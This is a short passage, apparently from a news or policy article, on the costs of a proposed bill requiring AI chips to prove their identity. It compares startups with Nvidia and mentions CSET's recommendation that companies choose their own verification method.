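The cost could be much higher for a chip that has no secure way to prove its identity. Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, but a startup whose chip can't do this might have to change the hardware and pay for new masks. A new leading-edge design would also take longer than the one-year deadline in the March version of the bill.

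Small makers would benefit most if the Commerce Department let companies choose their own method, as CSET recommends for an initial testing period. Cerebras, for example, sells large machines to a few customers, so inspectors could visit most of the sites. That would be much harder for Nvidia, which has millions of chips around the world.
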